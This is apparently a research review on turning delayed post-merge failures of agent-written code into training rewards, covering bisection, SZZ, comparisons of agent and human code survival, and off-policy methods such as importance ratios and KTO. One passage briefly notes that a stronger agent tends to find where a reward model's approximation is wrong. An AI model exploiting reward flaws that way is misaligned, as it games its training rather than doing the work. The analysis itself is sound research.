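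A training system would have to read the log of flag changes as well as the code history to catch such cases. It would also need the reason for each change, because teams turn flags off for business reasons too. If the partner team in version A had postponed its feature, the shop could have turned off the faster retries without touching the agent's code. Penalizing the agent for that would have been as undeserved as penalizing it for the revert.

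### Forty commits and one failure

Suppose each commit again has a 0.25% chance of breaking its deployment, and every commit in a failed deployment receives a penalty. With 40 commits per deployment, 9.5% of deployments fail, and only about one in 38 penalties falls on a faulty commit.

The penalties still carry some information, since a faulty commit always receives one and a sound commit receives one only 9.3% of the time. But training would need about 42 times as much data as with perfect labels, by the formula used earlier for attribution errors. Dividing one penalty among the 40 commits doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal as much as the noise.

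For faults this rare, training needs more data by a factor of roughly the number of commits in a deployment, so with five commits per deployment it would need only about five times as much. Harvey recommends small changes because teams can deliver them more easily and recover from them faster. Small changes would also make the reward more accurate.

Differences in deployment size can also bias the reward. A sound commit receives a penalty 9.3% of the time in a deployment of 40 commits and 1.0% of the time in a deployment of five. An agent whose team releases weekly could therefore receive undeserved penalties about nine times as often as an equally careful agent whose team releases every few hours.

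### Finding the guilty commit by bisection

If programmers can reproduce the failure with a test, they can use bisection to find which of the 40 commits caused it. Bisection repeatedly halves the list of possible commits. The test passes on the version before the first commit and fails on the version after the last one, so a program runs it on the version after commit 20. If the test passes there, one of commits 21 to 40 caused the failure, and the program next tests the version after commit 30. Forty commits need at most six tests, or about an hour if building and testing a version takes ten minutes. Git's *git bisect* command automates the search.

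The main complication is flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code. Suppose a test always fails on faulty versions but also fails 10% of the time on correct ones. If three of the six checks fall on correct versions, the chance that all three pass is 0.9³, or 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the search identifies the wrong commit.

Repeating the test solves most of this. If the program treats a version as faulty only after three failures in a row, each sound version has a 0.1% chance of being misjudged, and the whole search is right 99.7% of the time. A single pass clears a version, so the search needs only about 12 test runs instead of six, which adds about an hour in this example.

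A more flexible method keeps a running probability for each commit. Let $g$ be the probability, before a check, that the culprit is among the commits the checked version contains, and $\varphi$ the chance that the test fails on sound code. After $m$ failures in a row, the probability becomes

$$\frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,\varphi^m}$$

With $g$ = 0.5 and $\varphi$ = 0.1, one failure raises it to 91%, two to 99% and three to 99.9%. The program can stop as soon as one commit is likely enough to be the culprit. It can also start with higher probabilities for some commits, such as those that changed files the test uses. This saves test runs, but when there is little evidence, the starting probabilities can affect which commit it identifies. If large commits started with higher probabilities, the reward would be biased against large changes, as a defect predictor is.

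Repetition helps much less when the fault itself is rare. To be 95% sure that a version doesn't charge customers twice, the shop would have to watch about 15,000 live payments without a double charge, and each check would take 45 days. A programmer who understands the complaint can instead write a test that simulates a provider answering after ten seconds. The agent's version fails this test every time, so bisection works normally.

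Once the search finds a commit, the program can remove it from a copy of the current code and rerun the test. If the test passes, the program can merge the revert without waiting for a person. Such a revert is valuable for training because the reason for it is recorded, which people often fail to do when they revert a commit.

An automatic revert doesn't prove that the agent's code was bad. Suppose an old test requires a 30-second wait and the team has asked the agent for faster retries. Bisection would correctly identify the agent's commit as the one that broke the test, and reverting it would make the test pass, but the mistake would be in the test. Before applying a penalty, the training system would have to check whether the test still describes the behavior the team wants.

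### Bisection compared with SZZ

Bisection can begin as soon as there is a test for the failure, without waiting for a merged fix as SZZ must. In version B, it could begin on day 55 instead of day 60. Even if the shop had merged 40 commits a day since the agent's change, bisecting all 2,200 would take 12 checks. But neither method shortens the 55 days before the customer complained.

| | Bisection | SZZ |
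|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A test that passes on an old version and fails on a newer one | A bug-fixing commit |
| Evidence against a commit | The program's behaviour changes at that commit | The fix altered lines that the commit had last changed |
| Faults whose fix only adds lines | Can find them | Basic versions find nothing |
| Fault and fix in different files | Can find the fault | Basic versions miss it |
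| Old public repositories | Works if the old versions still build and run | Works from the history alone |

Bisection provides much stronger evidence of cause than SZZ does. When the fix rewrites Maria's retry line, SZZ traces the defect to her commit, but a test with a slow provider passes on her version and fails on the agent's. Bisection's result also doesn't depend on how a programmer writes the fix or whether they tidy up nearby code at the same time.

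Bisection finds the commit that changed behaviour under the conditions of the test, regardless of what its author could have known. Even if the provider had broken its promise to answer quickly, bisection with a test that simulates the slower provider would still identify the agent's commit. If two commits cause a failure only in combination, bisection returns the later one, even if the mistake was in the earlier one.

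The larger limitation is that many faults are hard to test for, such as timing faults and those that appear only under heavy traffic or with real customers' data. SZZ can trace such a fault once somebody has repaired it, even if nobody could reproduce it reliably. SZZ is also more practical for the millions of changes in public repositories, where old versions may need tools or services that no longer exist to run.

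Bisection is mainly useful with tests that programmers write after a failure in production. If the failing test already existed at the time of the merge, running every test on the agent's change would have given a training system most of the same information sooner.

### Rewarding a model for its deployments

The change failure rate is more useful for comparing model versions than for judging single changes. Suppose a company randomly assigns services to an old or a new version of its agent and keeps their changes in separate deployments. By a standard calculation, it would need about 430 deployments per version to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and about 8,100 to detect a rise from 5% to 6%. It would need more if failures cluster in a few services. A company with 100 suitable deployments a day for each version could detect the smaller rise in under three months, while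 a team that deploys once a day, alternating between the two versions, would need about 44 years.

The two versions should run at the same time. DX reports that the change failure rates of many organisations now swing by three percentage points in either direction, so anyone who simply compares the months before and after a model update could easily mistake an ordinary swing for an effect of the model.

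The definition of failure must also stay the same. Suppose a team made 100 deployments, rolled back two, repaired three with urgent fixes and mitigated another four by turning off a feature flag. Its change failure rate is 2% counting only rollbacks, 5% counting urgent fixes as well and 9% counting all three. Each definition is defensible, but if flags aren't counted, an agent could appear to improve only because the team started turning off flags instead of rolling back. Harvey recommends applying the metrics to one application or service at a time and warns that teams are likely to game them once they become targets.

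When scoring a single change, the training system should treat a failed deployment as a reason to investigate. It can leave all 40 commits without a reward until bisection or a person identifies the faulty one, then penalise only that commit. If the investigation finds that a server ran out of disk space, the system should not penalise any commit, although the deployment still counts as a failure in the team's statistics.

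## Does agent-written code fail after merge more often than human code?

Companies rarely publish their deployment logs, so public comparisons of agent and human code rely on what happened in the repository after the merge. Two recent studies find that agent code needs more repairs than human code, but a third finds that it introduces about as many bugs or slightly fewer. A fourth shows that researchers' choices can reverse the result for the same lines of code. Those choices will also affect any training reward based on these measures.

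### Four comparisons

Xia and Miller followed every line added in 182 repositories and recorded which later commit changed or removed it, and why. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used SZZ to look for bug-introducing changes in popular Python projects. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) returned to the code from their earlier survival study and analysed it in 88 ways.

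| Study | Data | Unit | Window | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | 182 repositories | Line | May 2025 to May 2026 | Modified about as often, but with 46% more corrective changes |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests | Pull request | 30 days after the merge | 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 agent and 2,275 human pull requests | Pull request | Up to 20 November 2025 | As many bug-introducing changes or fewer, mostly without a significant difference |
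| Rahman and colleagues | 2,802 pull requests in 215 repositories | Line, block of lines or pull request | At least five months, up to the end of 2025 | Copilot's code lasts longer; no reliable difference for Devin |

Xia and Miller use hazard ratios to compare how likely agent and human lines are to be changed or removed at any given moment. For modifications of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so an agent line was about 11% more likely to be changed or removed on a given day, but the interval is consistent with no difference. For corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), the ratio was 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.08). By day 180, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Commits that only adjusted style or formatting changed agent lines about half as often as human lines, which helps explain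 why the overall rates were similar.

They also ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for security weaknesses, on every commit. Agent commits added 14% more warnings per line than human commits, and 51% more severe ones. Such tools raise false alarms, but this result is useful independent support because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault later.

In their follow-up-fix study, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human merges only up to 28 June 2025. They found a verified fix after 74 agent merges (3.7%) and 95 human merges (2.3%). In the 218 repositories that contained both kinds of merge, the odds ratio was 1.62 (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The early cut-off left only four merges by Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot, so the result mostly concerns Codex and Devin.

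Their search for fixes may have favoured the human group. It covered only the agent and human pull requests in their dataset, and the human part seems to be a small sample. That part holds 5,044 merged pull requests for about 900 repositories over six months, or fewer than six per repository. By comparison, the 489 Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined averaged about 450 closed pull requests each, only 4% of them from agents.

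People made 89% of the verified fixes for human merges but only 27% of those for agent merges, so missing fixes by people would make human code look better than it is. If the dataset contained only half of the fixes that people made, the true rates would be about 4.7% for agent merges and 4.4% for human merges, and the difference would nearly disappear. If it contained even fewer, human code could have the higher rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same search rules to both groups, but that doesn't correct for this bias.

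Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched their samples more carefully. They divided the period in which agents were active in each repository into four equal parts, then drew as many merged human pull requests as agent ones from each part. This keeps differences between projects out of the comparison and gives bugs in both groups a similar amount of time to surface. Most of the differences they found with SZZ were not significant, which is best read as no clear difference. Codex accounts for about three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests they sampled from, so the result may be weak evidence about the other agents.

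### How SZZ and keywords can reverse the verdict

SZZ and a count of verified fixes can give different results for the same code. Suppose agents and people each merge 1,000 changes, and 37 of the agent changes and 23 of the human ones need a repair, roughly the rates in the follow-up-fix study. SZZ finds 70% of these. It also flags sound changes when an unrelated fix touches one of their lines, and the chance of that is 0.05% per line, as in the section on attribution errors. The typical agent change has 30 lines and the typical human one has 52.

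| | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Need a repair | 37 | 23 |
| Faulty and flagged by SZZ | 26 | 16 |
| Sound but flagged by SZZ | 14 | 25 |
| All flagged changes | 40 | 41 |

Agents have 60% more faulty changes in this example, but SZZ shows no difference between the two groups because it wrongly flags more of the human changes, which are larger. If agents also forgot necessary checks more often than people did, SZZ would make agents look better than people, because programmers fix such omissions by adding lines, which SZZ cannot trace to an earlier change. The change sizes in this example are invented. In the Python sample, pull requests from Codex and Copilot did change somewhat fewer lines than human ones, but those from Devin and Claude Code changed more.

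Verified fixes have a different limitation, because the search stopped after 30 days and missed later fixes. If agents' mistakes were found quickly and people's mistakes took half a year to find, people would have the lower count even if both groups made equally many.

Keyword rules also add errors, because a word such as "fix" in a commit message doesn't always mean a bug fix. Rahman and colleagues describe a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", which was the first to change 128 lines written by Devin and only restyled them. Keyword rules classed it as a bug fix, while two of three language models classed it as an improvement to existing code. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier study, a rule that searched for "auth" to find security work matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This raised the share of changes to agent code classed as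 preventive to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for human code.

Rahman and colleagues measured such errors by comparing the classifiers' labels with human labels for 618 commits. They scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Keyword rules scored 0.38. The three language models, alone or combined, scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the 0.68 agreement between two people who labelled 100 of the commits.

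The result for Devin depended on the classifier. The keyword rules labeled 30.6% of the commits that modified Devin's code as bug fixes, compared with 34.2% for human code, and the overall mix of reasons differed significantly. A majority vote of the language models gave 23.3% for Devin and 22.5% for human code, with no significant difference. After correction for the models' known errors, the share was about 24% for human code, Devin and the other agents. A reward based on the keyword rules would therefore have credited Devin with an advantage that probably came from the wording of commit messages.

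The human-labelled sample contains one contrary result. Bug fixes made up 28.1% of the changes to code from agents other than Devin and 21.1% of the changes to human code. This difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making two comparisons. There was no such gap when the language models classified the 4,155 commits that people had not labelled, so it may be specific to the sample.

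Classifying all 5,303 commits with three language models cost about $47, and the models did as well with only the commit message as with the code included. But they made many of the same mistakes. When all three agreed, they matched the human label 86% of the time, and when only two agreed, the majority matched it 54% of the time. A training system could withhold the penalty in those divided cases, about one in six, until a person has looked at the commit.

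Xia and Miller classified commits with rules based on file types, message prefixes and keywords, and used a language model only when the rules gave no clear answer. They report a kappa of 0.94 against one author's labels for 100 commits, well above the agreement between two people in the other study, although the categories differed. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they again found no significant difference in overall modification. The result for corrective changes depended on the classifier, so the 46% excess is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

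### Nine choices and 88 analyses

Rahman and colleagues identified nine choices that every study of this kind has to make.

| Choice | Alternatives they compared |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | By its line number, or by its identity through moves and renames |
| Which files to keep | With or without generated files and copies of other projects' code |
| What to count | Lines, blocks of consecutive added lines, or pull requests |
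| What counts as a modification | Any edit, or only one that changes the program's structure |
| How to find the reason for it | Keywords or language models |
| Which code to compare | Code from all repositories together, or only from the same repository |
| How to calculate uncertainty | Treat units as independent, or group them by pull request or repository |
| How long to observe | At least five months, or longer |
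| Who made the modification | The commit's author, with or without listed co-authors |

They combined the choices about tracking, files, units, definitions and comparisons into 44 analyses for each of two groups of agents. One group was Devin, which works on whole tasks by itself. The other was Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees. In each analysis, they tested whether agent code was modified sooner or later than human code, or whether there was no significant difference. The results measure how long code lasted before it was modified, which is only indirect evidence about failure.

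The method of calculating uncertainty mattered most for Devin. A single formatting commit can change hundreds of lines in one repository, so those lines aren't independent evidence. Clustering the errors by repository accounts for this. In one analysis of Devin's lines, clustering raised the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.008 to 0.38. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of independent data, so treating every line as independent overstated the evidence by a factor of roughly 2,000.

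Each cell below gives three counts, in this order: analyses that found agent code was modified later than human code, analyses that found no difference, and analyses that found it was modified sooner.

| Agents and comparison | Units independent | Clustered by pull request | Clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, all repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, same repository | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
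| Devin, all repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, same repository | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

The finding that code from supervised agents survives longer is fairly robust. About half of the analyses still show it when clustered by repository. To test whether this could be chance, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many analyses showing longer survival. Much of the effect comes from Copilot, whose lines were about 35% less likely to be modified than human lines in the same repositories. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included no difference.

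For Devin, the number of analyses that found earlier modification fell from 15 to three, which shuffled labels could easily produce. When Devin's code was compared with human code from the same repository, none of the 22 analyses found a difference in either direction. But only 31 repositories contained both, so the comparison could detect only a difference of about threefold and could miss Devin's code being modified twice as often as human code.

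Devin's results were strongly affected by one pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines made up 42% of all the Devin lines in the data, and few of them changed later. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request counted once, and 1.56 when each block of lines counted once. Removing the pdfme pull request raised the per-line ratio to 1.42. A reward averaged over lines would have the same weakness, because a few very large merges could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

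Including generated files raised the share of human lines that were modified from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because projects rebuilt bundled files automatically. Tracking lines by number distorted the results even more. When Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the modifications found this way had really happened, compared with 99% of those found by tracking lines by identity. The definition of a modification mattered less. Ignoring renamed variables, new values and formatting changed the size of the effects but never their direction.

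The length of the observation window may explain another disagreement. Thirty days after the merge, 90.4% of human lines were still unmodified, compared with 88.8% for supervised agents and 88.2% for Devin. The order reversed after 45 to 60 days. The early gaps are too small to be reliable, but they are consistent with a study by Popescu and others, cited by Rahman and colleagues, that followed code for at most three weeks. In that study, human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of five agents.

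### Most of the agents date from 2025

The code in these studies comes from early versions of the agents. The pull requests in the specification study date from December 2024 to July 2025, and nearly all of those from supervised agents date from May to July. The main comparison in the follow-up-fix study ends in June 2025, and the Python data ends in November 2025. Only Xia and Miller include code merged in 2026, and they combine all agents and months into one group.

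The result can change within a few months. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.95 for Devin overall but 0.61 for its pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onward. Devin may have improved, or people may have started giving it different tasks. We can't tell which from the pull request data, which include the product's name but not the model behind it. A team that trains a current agent should measure that agent's failure rate instead of starting from 1.62 or 1.46.

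### Subtracting the repository's usual failure rate

Repositories differ in how carefully people review code, how quickly they find bugs and how often they rewrite code. Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 repositories and attributed almost all of the variation in these ratios to real differences between projects. That estimate is probably too high, because they treated the lines within each repository as independent. Of the six project characteristics they tested, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a significant effect. The modification rate of agent code relative to human code was about 6% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share.

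A raw failure count therefore depends partly on which codebase an agent works in. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a startup's app, where nobody reviews code, and 100 to a public code library with strict reviewers. Each failed change gets a reward of −1, and every other change gets 0.

| | App | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Human changes that fail | 12% | 2% |
| Agent changes that fail | 8% | 4% |
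| Average raw reward | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| After subtracting the batch average (−0.06) | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| After subtracting the repository's human average | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The agent does better than people in the app and worse than people in the library. With the batch average as the baseline, its work scores negative in the app and positive in the library. Subtracting each repository's own human average instead reverses both signs.

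If the agent made many fresh attempts at every task, a fixed difference between repositories would cancel out of the average training update. Real projects usually merge one attempt per task, so the difference remains as noise. It becomes a bias when a system ranks changes from different repositories, trains a separate model to predict failures, or compares agent versions that worked in different repositories.

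For example, suppose version 1 of an agent has the failure rates in the table and makes 80% of its changes in the app. Version 2 is worse in both places, failing 9% of the time in the app and 5% in the library, but it makes 80% of its changes in the library. Overall, version 1 fails 7.2% of the time and version 2 fails 5.8%, so the worse version looks better on the raw count. With the human averages subtracted, version 1 scores +0.028 and version 2 scores −0.018.

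Agent-written changes must be compared with human changes of the same age, and automatic updates should be left out. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 supposedly human pull requests and estimated that 21% came from bots, mostly ones that update dependencies. Ideally, the human changes would also involve the same kind of work. If people keep the difficult work for themselves, an agent that fixes typos will have a lower failure rate than they do, even if its code isn't unusually good.

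Small repositories need a further adjustment. If 20 human changes have produced no failures, the true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. A common solution is to mix the repository's record with the overall rate $p_0$:

$$b = \frac{k + m\,p_0}{n + m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of failures among $n$ human changes, and $m$ sets the weight of the overall rate. With $p_0$ at 4% and $m$ at 50, the baseline for this repository would be 2.9%. As more human changes accumulate, the baseline depends more on the repository's own record.

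A baseline of human averages also can't remove the whole effect of missing review, because review changes the gap between agents and people as well as the general failure rate. Xia and Miller estimate that the modification rate of agent code relative to human code would be about 40% higher in a project that merges 80% of its requests without review than in one that merges 20%, though the lower end of their interval is close to no effect. A team that has run earlier versions of its agent in the same repositories can instead use those versions' failure rate as the baseline. The reward then measures whether the new version does better than the old one under the same reviewers.

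## How could a penalty that arrives weeks late be used in training?

A company can use failure rates to tell which version of its agent writes better code. To improve the agent, a training system also has to turn individual failures into updates, but by the time a failure appears, the company may have replaced the version that wrote the code. The closest published systems avoid this problem by using earlier signals.

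### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Each five-hour training cycle for Cursor's Composer model starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 that compared versions on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they don't state how long an edit had to stay in the code or how uncertain the figures are. If an edit only had to last until the end of the working day, the measure could miss a bug that charges customers twice two months later.

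The cycle is short because policy gradient training works best on-policy, meaning on outputs from the same version of the model that the update will change. Outputs from an older version are called off-policy. Cursor keeps its data on-policy or nearly so, but the rewards are still so noisy that training needs large batches. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training would be even harder, and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

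Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same concern in the next model's main training, which uses simulated coding sessions. The system sends new weights to the running model during an attempt, so that later steps come from a more recent version.

Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging finished work. The company is adapting its cycle to this change. A delay of several hours is still far shorter than the wait for most reverts at Sony.

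### A critic trained on merged code

At OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, Wang and colleagues trained a critic, a model that reads the record of an agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded. Their data contained roughly 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment for 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the user, skipped tests or was asked to undo the change.

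Only 4% of the segments had a code-survival label. The critic learned to predict the 24 features for all segments and the outcome for the labeled ones, so the unlabeled 96% still contributed to its training.

Survival here is the share of a segment's lines still present at the merge, so later events don't affect it. If the team merged the payment-retry edit as the agent wrote it, its survival would be 100% in versions A, B and C.

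Critics trained only on benchmark tasks were no better than chance at predicting real outcomes, with an AUC of 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival. With real sessions and the 24 features, the AUC was 0.58 for a critic trained on merges and 0.69 for one trained on survival. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better label.

That conclusion needs some caution because each critic was tested on the label it had learned, so the two figures come from different tests. Without the 24 features, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. The 0.69 also comes from only one of three ways of using survival, which counted a segment as successful only if all its lines survived. Critics trained the other two ways scored 0.51 and 0.54, below the critic trained on merges.

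No published system appears to train a coding agent on reverts or on bugs traced to a commit after it was merged, although a company could be doing so privately. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), every model-training method it covers learns from execution outcomes and records of the agent's actions. Evidence on how to use delayed penalties therefore has to come from related problems.

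### Penalizing an old version of the model

In Sony's project Y, the median delay before a revert was 24 days. At Cursor's pace, a company would release about 115 new versions in that time. The current version might no longer make the mistake, or it might make it more often.

The standard correction is the importance ratio. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the old policy gave to token number $t$ of its record, given the task and the tokens before it, and $p_t$ the probability that the current policy gives to the same token. For a record of $T$ tokens, the ratio is

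$$w = \frac{p_1}{q_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{q_2}\cdots\frac{p_T}{q_T}$$

Training multiplies each sample's contribution to the update by $w$. If the current model is half as likely to write the faulty change as the model that wrote it, the penalty counts half as much. A mistake that training has already corrected hardly counts. In theory, the average update is the same as with fresh data.

$w$ is unstable because it is a product over every token. If the current model gives each token in a 5,000-token record 0.1% more probability than the old model did, $w$ is $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148. If it gives each token in another record of the same length 0.1% less, $w$ is about 0.0067. The first record would then count about 22,000 times as much as the second.

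Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this problem with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The ESS equals the number of samples when all samples in a batch have the same weight, and is close to 1 when one sample dominates. The table shows how quickly it can fall, assuming that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03 (roughly a 3% change in probability) and that $w$ averages 1.

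| Tokens in the record | Median $w$ | ESS as a share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 41% |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | Less than 0.00001% |

If each record had 5,000 tokens, 1,000 old records would be worth about 11 fresh ones. These numbers are only illustrative, because real token ratios aren't independent. But records of coding work are long. The OpenHands segments averaged 38,000 tokens, including tool output that the agent didn't write.

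Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using data up to 10 updates old. Although they capped $w$ at 8, the ESS fell as a few samples came to dominate the updates, and accuracy dropped sharply. When they took smaller steps at low ESS and used a baseline that accounts for the weights, training remained stable on data up to 128 updates old.

Other results are more encouraging, but they come from short arithmetic problems. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on data up to 32 updates old. Clipping the ratios, which stops an update from pushing them further outside a set range, prevented any measurable loss of accuracy. Ignoring the data's age or using unclipped ratios lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*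 (2026) found that a method without ratios stayed stable when each batch was used for 16 updates, but predicts that the method would degrade on much older data.

A gap of 115 versions means at least 115 updates, and probably many more. Huang and colleagues' remedy might work for 115, but nobody seems to have tested it on coding records whose penalties arrive weeks late.

Old penalties can also make training collapse. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studied GRPO, a common policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. With old data and loose clipping, updates kept lowering the probability of the same penalized tokens, and training collapsed after those tokens had become far less likely than under the model that generated the data. Tight clipping prevented the collapse but discarded much of the training signal in the old data.

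A company may also start again from a different model. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, the open model it had also used for Composer 2. If training restarted from Kimi K2.5, Composer 2.5 isn't a later version of Composer 2, the model that made the mistakes, and a ratio between the two would mean little.

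Several other methods can use a late label without the old model's probabilities.

### Training a reward model on late labels

A team can train a reward model on old changes and their eventual outcomes, then use it to score new attempts by the current agent. These attempts are on-policy even though the labels are old. The reward model might learn from version B and similar cases that shortening a timeout before a repeated payment is risky, and give such an edit a low score within seconds. The label weights described earlier can correct for changes whose outcome is still unknown.

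This reward model is similar to the defect predictors discussed above, but its input can include the whole record of the agent's work as well as the resulting code. The OpenHands critic is the nearest example. Wang and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, counting only tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. It chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The critic trained on merges was almost as good, at 72.1%.

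*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the OpenHands critic with two other agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found no such benefit.

| Agent's model | Critic's choice | Random choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.4% | 58.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.0% | 64.5% | 78.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' test, the critic closed 38% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one, but in this test it closed none. This test used different models and different software to connect them to their tools, which may explain the failure. But a company that keeps updating its agent will also keep giving its reward model unfamiliar work to score.

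The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) raises the further objection that a reward model reduces users' varied intentions to a fixed approximation, and a stronger agent tends to find where that approximation is wrong. As with a defect predictor, new labels would correct these errors only after a delay.

Written criteria may work better than a trained critic. Yao and colleagues had a strong model compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and write criteria that separated them. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained on the resulting scores solved 51.6% of its test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. The scores agreed with the test results on only about 60% to 65% of pairs of attempts, so they apparently don't have to match closely to be useful. However, a reverted change usually comes with no successful attempt at the same task for the strong model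 to compare it with.

### Learning from unpaired good and bad examples

Many methods of learning from old records need both a good and a bad answer to the same request. KTO, introduced in 2024, only needs each answer to be labeled good or bad. This suits merged changes because there is usually only one per task.

KTO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each labelled passage $y$, written for task $x$, it calculates

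$$a = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z$$

where $z$ is a running average of the first term over all the labelled passages. A positive $a$ means that training has raised the passage's probability by more than the average. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta a) \;\text{ for good examples,} \qquad -\lambda_l\,\sigma(-\beta a) \;\text{ for bad ones}$$

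The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, $\beta$ controls its steepness, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the two kinds of example. Reducing the loss on a bad example means lowering the probability of the passage.

The S-shape also limits the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the push against a bad example is strongest at $a = 0$, falls to 42% of its maximum at $a = -20$, and is below 3% at $a = -50$. With $z$ near zero, a 5,000-token record reaches −50 once its tokens have lost an average of 1% of their probability. The weaker push should reduce the risk of driving old penalized tokens down until training collapses. Since the formula doesn't contain the old policy, the label can arrive after any number of releases.

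The Qwen Team tested a version called Span-KTO on 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers had used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model classified each reply by whether the engineer approved of the assistant's previous step. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Span-KTO applied the loss above to the assistant's approved and rejected passages, and trained the model to imitate the neutral ones.

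| Benchmark | Imitating every passage | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (internal) | 14.8% | 28.1% |

This is the best available evidence that a coding agent can learn from old, unpaired penalties. However, it compares the best version from each training run, and the labels came from the next message in the conversation, not from events weeks later.

Late labels would make the method harder to use. Negative examples would be much rarer, and most neutral examples would be changes with no recorded failure. Some of these would contain faults that nobody had caught, and an agent trained to imitate them would learn those faults. The team would also have to find good examples, the safest being changes whose lines had run many thousands of times over several months without a problem.

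### Filtering the training data

A simpler option is to leave reverted changes out of the data that the next model learns to imitate. Imitation doesn't require on-policy data, so it matters little that the label arrives late.

Wang and colleagues tested filtering by survival to the merge. They trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments and measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks it then solved.

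| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 46.2% |
| Segments the critic scored highest | 47.8% |
| Segments whose lines all survived to the merge | 50.4% |

With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about three points, so the critic's gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance, and the gain of 3.8 points from real outcomes is only suggestive.

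Removing bad examples can also do harm. When the Qwen Team dropped every passage that an engineer had rejected, the model's average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Keeping those passages at half the normal weight gave a score of 35.1%, but keeping them at 80% of the normal weight gave 44.4%. Dropping whole failed sessions brought no significant gain. A rejected passage may contain sensible work, such as finding the right file and running the tests, before the step the engineer objected to.

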